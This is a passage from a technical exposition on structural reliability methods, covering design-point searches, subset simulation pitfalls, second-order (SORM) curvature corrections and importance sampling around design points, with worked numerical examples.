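Sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a general method for constrained minimisation, accounts for the curvature directly. From a sideways error s, HL-RF moves to −βκs, a change of (1 + βκ)s when the right change is s. On the strongly curved surface in the table, the change is 2.5 times as large as it should be. SQP estimates the factor 1 + βκ from changes in the gradient between steps and divides the change by it. Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010), in *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis*, used an optimiser of this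 type with derivatives computed inside the structural model. They put the usual number of evaluations of g in a FORM analysis at 10 to 100, but each step takes more computation as the number of inputs grows.

Neither remedy helps when the search has settled on the wrong local minimum. Only restarting the search does, and *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) restarts it from random points. Even so, if a tenth of the starts lead to the nearest point, twenty independent starts will all miss it 12% of the time.

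### Noisy and finite-difference gradients

Many simulators return g without its gradient. The analyst can then estimate the gradient by moving each input by a small amount h and dividing the change in g by h, which takes one extra run per input. If each value of g can be wrong by up to ε, the slope can be wrong by up to 2ε/h. A larger h reduces this error but adds a second error of about h|g″|/2, where g″ is the second derivative. The two errors are equal at h = 2√(ε/|g″|).

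For ε = 0.0001 and g″ = 0.5, the best h is about 0.03. Sharma and colleagues' ChatGPT code uses 0.00001, which works for the exact polynomial in their test. With a simulator that is repeatable only to 0.0001, that h could cause an error of 20 in a slope whose true value is 1.

Each search method suffers in its own way:

- In HL-RF, a gradient that is wrong by an angle θ moves the next point sideways by about βθ. With β = 3 and random errors of 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees, the search on the mildly curved surface never settles. Its points keep scattering around the design point with a standard deviation of about 0.19.
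- In the improved version, the merit function multiplies any error in g by c. Near the solution, the algorithm may reject good steps or accept bad ones, and the proof no longer applies because the computed direction may not lower m.
- SQP divides differences between gradients by the distance between points. As the steps shrink, noise dominates the curvature estimate.
- Restarts end at scattered points that can look like several design points. The analyst should merge any that are no further apart than repeated searches from a single start.

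*Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis* identifies two problems that structural models add. Some material models have gradients that jump, which stops the search from converging. A long step can also land so deep in the failure region that the simulator crashes and returns no value. Capping the step length helps with the crashes, but zero or missing gradients need other methods.

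Another option is to search on a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to simulator runs. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) did this for the stability of a soil slope, because its neural-network model did not supply the gradient directly. HL-RF on three surrogates gave β values of 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13. The corresponding FORM probabilities ran from 0.107 to 0.130, all within the Monte Carlo interval. The study then evaluated the slope's factor of safety at all three design points with the network and with two conventional methods. This check matters because errors in a surrogate can lead the search to a point where the real system is safe.

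### Several design points

A structure that can fail in several ways may have a design point for each. Armen Der Kiureghian and Taleen Dakessian proposed finding them one at a time by adding a bulge to g around every point already found. The bulge is a smooth positive function,

B(u) = a(r² − |u − u*|²)² for |u − u*| < r, and zero elsewhere,

with radius r = γβ. The height a is just large enough to push the surface back by about δβ at the old design point, and the analyst chooses γ and δ. The next search runs on g + B, where the old solution no longer counts as failure.

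Trần and Staat (2014), in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, applied the method to a frame with random horizontal load, vertical load and yield stress, using γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.3. Five searches gave these results:

| Search | Distance from origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.083 | frame sways sideways |
| 2 | 3.240 | combined sway and beam collapse |
| 3 | 3.461 | beam collapses |
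| 4 | 3.307 | false minimum |
| 5 | 4.070 | false minimum |

The false minima arise at the foot of a bulge, where the deformed surface rejoins the original one and can be closer to the origin than the surface around it. The fourth point was 1.218 from the first, just inside the 1.233 radius of the bulge there. Its distance from the origin did not show that it was false, because it was closer than the genuine design point for beam collapse. Another test is to remove the bulges and restart the search from the suspect point. The search stays at a genuine design point but should move from a false one back to a point already found.

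Trần and Staat stopped after these two false minima because, in practical experience, searches reach false points only when no genuine ones remain. This rule is useful but not guaranteed to hold. The radius of the bulge also matters, because the first two design points are 1.54 apart and a γ above about 0.5 would have put the second inside the first bulge.

The additional design points raised the FORM estimate of the failure probability from 0.00102 for sway alone to about 0.0014 for all three modes together. Once the analyst has all the design points, importance sampling can draw from several centres.

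### Breitung's case against searching by subset simulation

Subset simulation does not use gradients. It draws perhaps 1,000 points, keeps the 10% with the lowest g, and uses random walks from these to generate 1,000 more points with g below that cutoff. It repeats this until the cutoff reaches zero, then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate pf. Many engineers use it both to find the failure region and to estimate its probability.

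Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects that subset simulation extrapolates from an initial Monte Carlo sample and relies on unstated assumptions about the shape of the failure region. He gives counterexamples using functions that violate those assumptions.

The method can miss the failure region that contributes most of pf. Suppose a system fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5, and g is the smaller of two margins. The margin for u₂ is 5 − u₂. The margin for u₁ stays at 6 until u₁ reaches 3.5, then falls steadily to zero at 4. Almost all of pf, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, comes from u₁. But the tenth of the first 1,000 points with the lowest g consists of those with u₂ above about 1.28. A point near the u₁ failure region would need u₁ above 3.69 to be included, and 89% of first samples contain no such point. Later stages seldom find that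 region. The typical run ends at u₂ = 5 with an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

Replacing the first margin with 4 − u₁ leaves the failure region unchanged and removes the trap. So subset simulation brings back some of the dependence on the form of g that Hasofer and Lind eliminated. The method uses only the ranking of points, so cubing all of g has no effect, but rescaling one margin relative to another can change the result. Yang, Cao and colleagues study this for linear, exponential and scaled forms in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, and propose an improved version of the method.

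Defenders of the method accept that it can fail. Siu-Kui Au, who introduced it with James Beck in 2001, co-wrote that study, and OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* cites Breitung and a 2014 book by Au and Wang for counterexamples. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, offer a variant for cases where the random walks cannot reach every part of the region they should cover. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe failure regions with several dominant parts as a prominent challenge.

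The counterexamples prove that subset simulation can be badly wrong without any warning, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice. A design-point search can miss failures too. In the example above, HL-RF started from the origin goes to (0, 5) and misses the nearer point at (4, 0), because nothing in g along the way indicates that it exists. A restart from (5, 0) finds the nearer point in one step. Looking for failures in many directions far from the origin protects the analyst, whichever method follows.

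### Checks before using the point

Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)*, part of the manual for a commercial simulation package, states that FORM provides no measure of its own accuracy, so the analyst has to test the design point separately. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, built language-model agents that take an analysis from a written problem to an interpreted result. The agents' results need the same test because ordinary solver code produces the numbers.

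1. **Is g near zero?** Song divides g by its value at the start and requires a result below 0.001. This test is not enough alone. In the OpenTURNS example, the first full step from the origin lands at (0, 14.4), where g is exactly zero but the distance is more than four times β.
2. **Does the gradient line up with u\*?** With α computed as −∇g/|∇g| at the final point, the length of u − (α·u)α should also be close to zero. It is 14.4 at the false solution just described and 2.0 at either end of the cycle in the first table. A correct design point at a corner of the surface, as in the weld example, fails this test. Ditlevsen and Madsen handle corners by projecting the origin onto the intersection of the tangent planes.
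3. **Do different starts agree?** The analyst should include starts well away from the origin and keep every distinct point that passes the first two tests. The smallest distance is β, but the other points may still contribute to pf.
4. **Do failures occur where they should?** Moving slightly outwards from u\* along α should produce failure, and moving slightly inwards should not. About half of a hundred draws from a standard normal density centred at u\* should fail if the surface is nearly flat. For the strongly curved surface in the first table, the proportion is 41% at the true design point and only 8% at either end of the cycle.
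5. **Are there failures in other directions?** The analyst can run the simulator at random points at distance β or slightly beyond, and start a new search from any unexpected failure. In the two-margin example, a search that had stopped at (0, 5) would be exposed quickly, because 20% of directions at distance 5 reach the other failure region. If the same system had 18 more inputs with no effect on failure, fewer than one direction in 100,000 would do so.

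## Correcting the estimate for a curved failure boundary

The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the failure boundary as flat, so it overestimates the failure probability when the boundary curves away from the origin and underestimates it when the boundary curves towards the origin. The second-order reliability method (SORM) corrects the estimate using the boundary's curvature at the design point.

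### Principal curvatures

Rotate the axes of standard normal space so that the last one, yₙ, lies along α. The other n − 1 axes then point sideways from the design point. With suitable sideways axes, the surface near the design point is approximately

yₙ = β + ½(κ₁y₁² + … + κₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁²).

The numbers κᵢ are the principal curvatures, positive where the surface bends away from the origin. If κ₁ is 0.2, the surface has receded by 0.1 one unit to the side. Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, review the usual way to compute the curvatures:

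1. Take the Hessian of g at u*, which is the n × n matrix of its second derivatives, and divide it by |∇g|. Call the result B.
2. Build a rotation matrix H whose last row is α and compute A = HBHᵀ.
3. Delete the last row and column of A. The eigenvalues of what remains are the κᵢ.

The earlier example with x₁x₂ = 10 has two inputs, so it has only one sideways direction, (−0.65, 0.76). At the design point, the gradient of g in standard normal space has length 7.45, and the second derivative of g in the sideways direction is 1.92. The curvature is therefore 1.92/7.45 = 0.26.

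Step 3 discards the second derivatives that involve yₙ. Zhao and Ono complain that nobody had adequately studied the resulting error.

### Breitung's formula

For given sideways coordinates, let t = ½Σκᵢyᵢ² be the distance by which the surface has receded. Failure then requires yₙ to exceed β + t, which has probability Φ(−β − t). Averaging over the sideways coordinates gives pf for the paraboloid:

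pf = E[Φ(−β − t)].

When β is large and t is small, the normal tail falls off almost exponentially, so Φ(−β − t) ≈ Φ(−β)·exp(−βt). The exponential splits into one factor per direction, and each factor has a simple average:

E[exp(−½βκᵢyᵢ²)] = (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

Multiplying these together gives the formula that Karl Breitung published in 1984:

pf ≈ Φ(−β) · Π (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

The ratio of this estimate to the true value tends to 1 as β goes to infinity with every βκᵢ held fixed. In that limit t shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so the neglected t² term in the exponent vanishes.

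For x₁x₂ = 10, Breitung's formula lowers FORM's 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ from numerical integration.

### Two refinements for moderate β

Hohenbichler and Rackwitz replaced the decay rate β with the exact rate at which ln Φ(−β) falls, which is φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density:

pf ≈ Φ(−β) · Π (1 + κᵢφ(β)/Φ(−β))^(−1/2).

At β = 3 the exact rate is 3.28. On a true paraboloid this estimate is never too low, because ln Φ is concave and the formula replaces it with its tangent.

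Lars Tvedt instead added two terms to Breitung's formula. Write P(s) for Π(1 + sκᵢ)^(−1/2) and c for βΦ(−β) − φ(β), which is always negative. In the form that OpenTURNS's *SORM* gives, up to notation, Tvedt's estimate is

pf ≈ Φ(−β)P(β) + c[P(β) − P(β + 1)] + (β + 1)c[P(β) − Re P(β + i)],

where i is the imaginary unit and Re takes the real part. Both refinements use the same curvatures as Breitung's formula, so they need no further runs of the model.

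### A hundred inputs with slight curvature

Suppose a problem has 100 inputs, β = 3 and a curvature of 0.02 in each of the 99 sideways directions. The surface recedes by only 0.01 one unit to the side, so it looks flat in any two-dimensional plot. FORM gives Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻³. In Breitung's formula, each direction contributes a factor of 1.06^(−1/2) = 0.971, a reduction of 3%. The 99 factors multiply to 0.056, which lowers the estimate to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

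An essentially exact answer is available because all the curvatures are equal. The sum of the 99 squared sideways coordinates has a chi-square distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. With f₉₉ as its density, the 99-dimensional average becomes a single integral, as Zhao and Ono point out:

pf = ∫₀^∞ Φ(−3 − 0.01q) f₉₉(q) dq = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The sum averages 99, so at a typical sideways position the surface has receded by 0.99 and lies almost 4 units out along α. This recession also makes Breitung's formula inaccurate, because its derivation neglects a factor of exp(−t²/2), which is close to 1 for small t but about 0.6 when t is near 1.

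Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions*, takes a different limit, in which the number of inputs grows instead of β. By the central limit theorem, t is then approximately normal, which gives

pf ≈ Φ(−(β + ½Σκᵢ) / √(1 + ½Σκᵢ²)).

| Method | pf | Ratio to the integral |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 35 |
| Breitung | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 |
| Hohenbichler and Rackwitz | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 |
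| Tvedt | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.71 |
| Adhikari | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| One-dimensional integral | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

Raising β while holding βκ at 0.06 shows Breitung's limit at work. The formula is 95% too high at β = 3, 20% too high at β = 6 and 5% too high at β = 12. Adding directions at β = 3 has the opposite effect:

| Directions with κ = 0.02 | Integral | Breitung | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.03 |
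| 30 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 |
| 99 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 |
| 300 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 82 |

Zhao and Ono found the same drift in their tests. With β = 2 and curvatures of 0.1, Tvedt's formula stopped giving valid probabilities beyond 30 inputs, because its two negative terms outweigh the first. Adhikari compared the many-input formula with Monte Carlo simulation on paraboloids with 100 and 300 curved directions of unequal curvature. The formula matched the simulation very well with 300 directions and acceptably with 100, especially at low β, although Adhikari's criterion for a small error called for 220 inputs. The formula is inaccurate with few inputs, so it complements Breitung's formula but cannot replace it.

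### Surfaces that bend towards the origin

The correction raises pf when the curvatures are negative. With 99 curvatures of −0.02 and β = 3, the integral gives 0.023, which is 17 times FORM's estimate. Breitung's formula gives 0.029, and Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's gives 0.039. The steeper decay rate in Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's formula improved the estimate when the surface bent away from the origin, but it makes the estimate worse here.

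As βκ approaches −1, the factor (1 + βκ)^(−1/2) grows without limit, although the true probability stays finite. A circle of radius β around the origin has curvature −1/β. A surface with nearly this curvature stays at almost the same distance from the origin over a wide stretch, so the design point is only slightly closer to the origin than the points around it. The curvature at a design point cannot be below −1/β, so a negative value of 1 + βκ means that the search has failed to find one.

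The refinements of Breitung's formula break down at milder negative curvatures than the original. At β = 3, Breitung's formula applies only if every curvature is above −0.333. The limit is −0.305 for Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's formula and −0.25 for Tvedt's. With two inputs and a single curvature of −0.3, numerical integration over the parabola gives a failure probability of 0.0030. Breitung's formula gives 0.0043, Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's gives 0.011, and Tvedt's does not apply. The singularity can also disrupt automated design. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) lists it among the drawbacks of SORM, along with the loss of accuracy in Breitung's formula at small to moderate β.

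A cautious alternative is to count everything outside the sphere of radius β as failure. *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020) describes a method by Chai and Leira that uses this assumption to choose extreme design conditions and is always conservative. But with 100 inputs, a typical draw lies about 10 units from the origin, so at β = 3 the bound on the failure probability is practically 1.

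### What the curvatures cost

*Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extra computation SORM needs over FORM to the Hessian. Estimating these second derivatives by finite differences takes roughly one simulator run for every pair of inputs, or about 5,000 for 100 inputs, whereas a search step with finite-difference gradients takes 101. Second derivatives also amplify simulator noise more than gradients do.

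Some optimisers build an approximate Hessian from the gradients they have already computed, which requires no extra runs. But each step gives the curvature in only one new direction, so a search that ends after six steps cannot determine 99 curvatures.

Der Kiureghian and De Stefano's *Efficient Algorithm for Second‐Order Reliability Analysis* (1991) uses gradients near the design point instead of computing the Hessian. The algorithm finds the curvatures one at a time, starting with the largest in magnitude, and can stop when the latest one is small enough. The paper applies it to a finite-element model with 99 random variables. It works well when a few curvatures are much larger than the rest and the simulator can supply gradients with little computation. But on the hundred-input paraboloid, the first curvature found would be 0.02, and an analyst who stopped there would lower the FORM estimate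 by only 3% when it is 35 times too high.

Computing the sum of the curvatures guards against that mistake. Zhao and Ono show that the sum equals the trace of B minus αᵀBα, which can be computed without a rotation or eigenvalues. This takes two extra runs along each input axis and two along α, for a total of 202 runs with 100 inputs. Zhao and Ono then give every direction the average curvature and use the one-dimensional integral, or an empirical formula fitted to it. The method fails when curvatures of opposite sign cancel. For curvatures of 0.2 and −0.2 at β = 3, the sum is zero and the method returns FORM's estimate, whereas Breitung's formula raises that estimate by 25%.

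Point fitting estimates curvature from points on the surface instead of from derivatives. Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang introduced it in *Second‐Order Reliability Approximations* (1987). The analyst moves a fixed distance from the design point in both directions along each sideways axis, then searches parallel to α for the place where g is zero. The distance between the surface and the tangent plane there gives a curvature for that side. Fortuna's *Second-Order Reliability Methods*, the manual of a software package, recommends point fitting for strongly nonlinear surfaces whose shape differs between the two sides of the design point.

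With 100 inputs, point fitting has to find 198 points, which takes about 600 runs if each point needs three. Der Kiureghian and colleagues report that the method is insensitive to noise. An error in the position of the surface changes the curvature by roughly twice that error divided by the square of the sideways distance, so large sideways steps reduce the effect. The method's weakness is that its result depends on the choice of axes. If the surface recedes by 0.2y₁y₂, its principal curvatures are 0.2 and −0.2, but they lie along the diagonals, so point fitting along y₁ and y₂ finds no curvature. The second part of *New Approximations for SORM* (1999) describes another version of point fitting, which uses neither the Hessian nor gradients.

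Breitung's formula can give nearly the same result with computed curvatures as with fitted points. For a structural member under two bending moments and an axial load, Song obtains failure probabilities of 0.0091 with computed curvatures and 0.0089 with fitted points, compared with 0.0068 from FORM.

All these formulas assume a smooth surface. Some neural networks produce a boundary made of flat pieces, which has zero curvature almost everywhere, so Hessian-based SORM gives the same estimate as FORM. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) calls FORM and SORM central to structural and mechanical reliability, but finds them less effective when the boundary is irregular.

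### The same formulas from large deviation theory

Large deviation theory describes how quickly the probability of a rare event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme. It assigns each outcome a rate I, which is higher for less likely outcomes, and estimates the probability of failure as exp(−I) at the failure point with the lowest rate. Researchers in this field call that point the instanton. For standard normal inputs, I = |u|²/2, so the instanton is the design point and β = √(2I).

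*Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory* (Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to guide the design of structures. The estimate is crude on its own because it ignores curvature and is too large. At β = 3 it gives exp(−4.5) = 0.011, about eight times Φ(−3).

*Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies first- and second-order estimates to power grids, which lose their stable operating state when loads cross a boundary. The first-order estimate, Φ(−√(2I)), is the same as FORM. The second-order estimate multiplies this by Π(1 − βνᵢ)^(−1/2), which is Breitung's correction with the sign of the curvature reversed. The grid model has no explicit g, so the method computes the curvatures from how the boundary's normal vector turns.

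The first test used a two-node grid with two uncertain loads. Its failure boundary bends towards the average load. Reducing the scatter of the loads in ten steps lowered the collapse probability from 0.25 to 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each step raised β and reduced the curvature κ by the same factor, so βκ stayed fixed, as in Breitung's limit, and the correction factor was 1.10 at every step. In the rarest case, importance sampling gave 4.03 × 10⁻⁷, the first-order formula (FORM) 3.68 × 10⁻⁷ and the second-order formula 4.05 × 10⁻⁷. As collapse became rarer, FORM remained about 9% too low, while the second-order error fell from 6% to 0.4%.

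On a five-node grid with six uncertain loads, the second-order formula took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for the first-order formula and 11.1 seconds for importance sampling with 3,000 draws. The second-order and sampling estimates differed by 4.9% at a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sampling noise could explain this gap, since 3,000 draws centred on the design point would give a standard error of about 5% at that probability.

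The large-deviation approach also handles loads drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. It applies the second-order formula to each component, using the boundary point nearest that component's mean, and adds the weighted results. In the two-node test with such a mixture, the largest error fell from 13.4% to 5.3%.

None of these tests had more than ten uncertain inputs, even on a grid with 118 nodes. The theory's limit, like Breitung's, keeps the number of inputs fixed while failure becomes rarer. For the hundred-input paraboloid, the second-order formula would give the same 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ as Breitung's, which is twice the correct value.

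## Sampling around the design point

FORM and SORM estimate the failure probability from the design point by assuming a shape for the failure boundary. Sampling around the design point u* does not need this assumption, so the estimate reflects any curves and corners in the boundary near u*. However, the estimate has some random error, and sampling usually takes a few hundred extra runs.

### The estimator

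The usual sampling density is a standard normal density moved from the origin to u*. The weight of a draw u is the ratio of the original density to the moved one:

exp(−|u|²/2) / exp(−|u − u*|²/2) = exp(−u*·u + β²/2).

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n independent standard normal numbers and add them to u* to get a point u.
2. Convert u to the original inputs and run the simulator, whether it models a steel frame or a driver assistance system.
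3. Record q = exp(−u*·u + β²/2) if g ≤ 0, and q = 0 otherwise.
4. After N draws, take the average as the estimate, p̂ = (1/N) Σ qᵢ.
5. Compute the coefficient of variation from the same values, δ² ≈ Σ(qᵢ − p̂)² / [N(N − 1)p̂²], and continue drawing until δ is low enough.

*A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) gives this estimator and stopping rule, and notes that engineers commonly accept a δ of up to 10%. Because δ is an estimate, it can fall below the target early by chance. Requiring a minimum number of failures, such as 50, guards against that.

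The bar with mean strength 200 and mean load 100 has its design point at (−1.54, 2.31). A draw at (−1, 3) gives a strength of 180 and a load of 190, so the bar fails and the draw counts as exp(−8.46 + 3.85) = 0.0099. A draw at (−2, 1.5) gives a strength of 160 and a load of 145, so the bar survives and the draw counts as zero. The bar fails in about half of all draws, and the average of these values, zeros included, approaches the true failure probability of 0.0028.

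### How many draws a flat boundary needs

The variance of the estimate depends on the average of q². With φ as the n-dimensional standard normal density, each failure point contributes φ(u)²/φ(u − u*) to this average. Completing the square gives

φ(u)² / φ(u − u*) = exp(β²) · φ(u + u*).

The last factor is a normal density centred at −u*, on the opposite side of the origin. The second moment E[q²] is therefore exp(β²) times the probability that a draw centred at −u* fails. A flat boundary lies 2β from −u*, so

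E[q²] = exp(β²) Φ(−2β),

δ² = (1/N) [exp(β²) Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1].

For the bar, the second moment is 3.18 × 10⁻⁵ and the bracket equals 3.14. A δ of 10% therefore takes about 310 draws, compared with about 36,000 for plain Monte Carlo. The saving grows quickly as failure becomes rarer:

| β | pf | Draws around u* for δ = 10% | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 230 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 340 | 74,000 |
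| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 450 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 570 | 350 million |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 690 | 100 billion |

Each extra unit of β requires little more than a hundred additional draws. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula because the weight depends only on how far a draw lies along α.

### Curved boundaries

FORM is exact for the bar, so sampling only confirms its estimate. When the failure surface is curved, sampling removes FORM's bias because it classifies each draw with g itself rather than a linear approximation.

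On the hundred-input paraboloid with β = 3, FORM's estimate was 35 times too high. Only 16% of draws around the same design point fail, because the surface curves away in so many directions. Even so, about 1,100 draws are enough to estimate the correct failure probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a δ of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 2.6 million.

Measuring a small correction to the FORM estimate takes more draws. Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016) work through a function of seven normal inputs with β = 3.41 in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*. FORM gives 3.21 × 10⁻⁴, while SORM and 100 million plain Monte Carlo runs both give about 3.38 × 10⁻⁴. A δ of 10% is too large to detect this 5% difference reliably. Reducing δ to 1% would take about 38,000 draws around the design point, or 30 million with plain Monte Carlo.

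FORM can also greatly underestimate the probability of failure. *A general framework* describes a 23-bar truss that fails when six random loads bend it by 11 centimetres or more. With independent loads, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.37 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ estimated from ten million Monte Carlo runs. Sampling around the design point should reveal an error of this size, provided that the failures FORM leaves out lie near that point.

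This condition fails when the surface wraps around the origin, as in the earlier example of a system that is safe only within 3 units of the origin. With two inputs, the boundary is a circle, and every point on it is a design point. Sampling around just one of them would take more than three billion draws for a δ of 10%, compared with about 9,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

### Where to put the centre and how far to spread the draws

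If the centre lies at distance c along α and the flat surface at distance β, the second moment becomes exp(c²)Φ(−β − c). For β = 3, this gives:

| Distance of the centre | Draws that fail | Draws for δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4,600 |
| 2 | 16% | 760 |
| 3 | 50% | 340 |
| 4 | 84% | 520 |
| 5 | 98% | 2,400 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 27,000 |

A centre too deep in the failure region is harder to notice than one on the safe side, which produces few failures. Nearly every draw fails, so the sample looks productive, but few draws land just beyond the surface, where most of pf comes from. With the centre at 6, half of all samples of 100 draws contain nothing between 3 and 3.6, the range that holds 88% of pf. In those samples, both the estimate and its computed δ are usually too low.

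A sideways error of s multiplies the second moment by exp(s²). An error of 0.1 adds only 1%, so the search doesn't have to locate u* very precisely. An error of 1 nearly triples the second moment, and an error of 2 multiplies it by about 55.

Analysts sometimes widen the density in case the centre is wrong. If the standard deviation is σ instead of 1, each sideways direction multiplies the second moment by σ²/√(2σ² − 1). For σ = 1.2 this is an increase of only 5% per direction, which hardly matters with two inputs. With 99 sideways directions, the same σ multiplies the second moment by 128, and with 1,000 inputs even σ = 1.05 multiplies it by 76. This agrees with *Important sampling in high dimensions*, which finds that design-point densities are usable with many inputs only if their covariance matrix stays close to the identity.

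Narrowing the sampling density is riskier. If σ is below 0.71 in a direction where the failure region extends without limit, the estimate has infinite variance, because the density falls off too fast to sample rare but heavily weighted failures often enough.

### Designs from the 1980s

*An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation* (Harbitz, 1986) uses only the distance β. No failure lies inside the sphere of radius β around the origin, so the method draws from the original distribution only outside it. Every failure has the same weight, the probability of falling outside the sphere. For a flat surface at β = 3, reaching a δ of 10% takes about 720 draws with two inputs, 8,000 with five and 39,000 with ten. The advantage disappears as inputs are added because almost every ordinary draw then lies outside the sphere. The search must also have found the nearest failure,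 since a sphere that is too large excludes real failures. *A stratified beta-sphere sampling method combined with important sampling and active learning* (Hong, Song and colleagues) later used several spheres to divide the space into layers.

Most early applications also used the direction of the design point. Schuëller and Stix's *A critical appraisal of methods to determine failure probabilities* (1987) cites the ISPUD manual for design-point sampling. *A brief explanation of importance sampling* credits the widely used version, a normal density centred at FORM's design point, to Robert Melchers (1989). Compared with Harbitz's method, Melchers's version stays efficient with many inputs but can miss failures in directions other than that of the design point. Melchers's *Radial Importance Sampling for Structural Reliability* (1990) presents a method that works along radial directions and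 screens out samples outside the failure region.

Christian Bucher's adaptive version starts with a sample around u*. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the analyst uses the failed draws to estimate the mean and covariance of the inputs given failure, then samples from a normal density with those values. The analyst can repeat this several times. For the bar, the adapted density is centred at 3.07 along α, with a standard deviation of 0.28 in that direction, and 86% of its draws fail.

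That standard deviation is well below 0.71, so the variance is formally infinite. The practical loss is small for the bar because only about 1% of pf lies beyond a distance of 4, where the adapted density rarely places samples. The scheme works less well with many inputs, since a covariance matrix for 100 inputs has 5,050 separate entries to estimate. *Important sampling in high dimensions* concludes that densities built from random preliminary samples generally don't work with many inputs. A single normal density also fits poorly when failures form several clusters. *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* presents a later adaptive method for such failure regions.

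### A failure region the sample never reaches

Suppose a system fails if its standard normal input v is above 3 or below −3.2. The true failure probability is Φ(−3) + Φ(−3.2) = 0.00135 + 0.00069 = 0.00204. An analyst who has found only the nearer design point samples around +3 and typically gets these results:

| Draws | Estimate | Computed δ | Chance of any draw below −3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00135 | 5.8% | 3 in 10 million |
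| 10,000 | 0.00135 | 1.8% | 3 in a million |
| 100,000 | 0.00135 | 0.6% | 3 in 100,000 |

The estimate is 34% too low, and more draws only make it look more certain. A draw at −3.2 would have a weight of 1.3 million, and a single one among 10,000 draws would raise the estimated probability to 133. The true variance includes these huge weights, which almost never appear in a sample, so reaching a true δ of 10% would take 82 billion draws, compared with 49,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

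The estimator is still unbiased here, because a normal density is positive everywhere. But the average of its estimates would get close to the true value only after unrealistically many repetitions.

Sampling around the design point can also miss failures that don't lie in the opposite direction. In the weld example, the nearest failure point belongs to defective bars, but sound bars account for almost half of pf. Only about 7 in 1,000 draws around that point produce a failed sound bar. Reaching a δ of 10% would take about 420,000 draws, compared with 18,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

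Real structures can have several important design points too. *Reliability of uncertain dynamical systems with multiple design points* (1999) found that more than one contributed significantly to the failure probability of structures with a tuned mass damper, a weight on springs that absorbs vibration. The damper becomes less effective if the structure turns out stiffer or softer than planned, so failures can lie in opposite directions.

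### Sampling at several design points

The remedy is a mixture. For each draw, the analyst first picks design point uₖ* with probability ωₖ, then draws from a standard normal density centred there. The weight of a failure at u is

1 / Σ ωₖ exp(uₖ*·u − βₖ²/2).

The sum includes every design point, regardless of which one produced the draw. In the example with failures above 3 and below −3.2, sampling around each design point with equal probability reduces the weight of a draw at −3.2 from 1.3 million to 0.012. About 390 draws are then enough to estimate the total failure probability of 0.00204 with a δ of 10%. For the weld, adding a second centre at the sound bars' design point reduces the number of draws needed from 420,000 to about 500.

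A natural choice is to make ωₖ proportional to the estimated failure probability around each point. Using Φ(−βₖ) as the estimate gives weights of 0.66 and 0.34 in the first example, which then needs about 350 draws, practically the fewest possible with this mixture. When the curvatures differ, SORM gives better proportions. *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) uses asymptotic estimates of this type to speed up the sampling. *Multimodal Simulation Method for System Reliability Analysis* (1993) also makes the sampling density proportional to the ideal one at the most important point.

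The analyst should not let any ωₖ become tiny. Giving the second point in the example only 1% of the draws raises the number of draws required to about 5,300. Equal proportions are a safe default because, with r design points, the second moment is at most r times its value under the best proportions.

Sometimes, such as when the boundary is flat, the analyst can sample each component's failure region exactly. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) describes a mixture of the components' ideal densities, weighted by their failure probabilities. Each draw contributes the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of components that fail at that point. In the two-sided example, the failures never overlap, so every draw gives exactly 0.00204.

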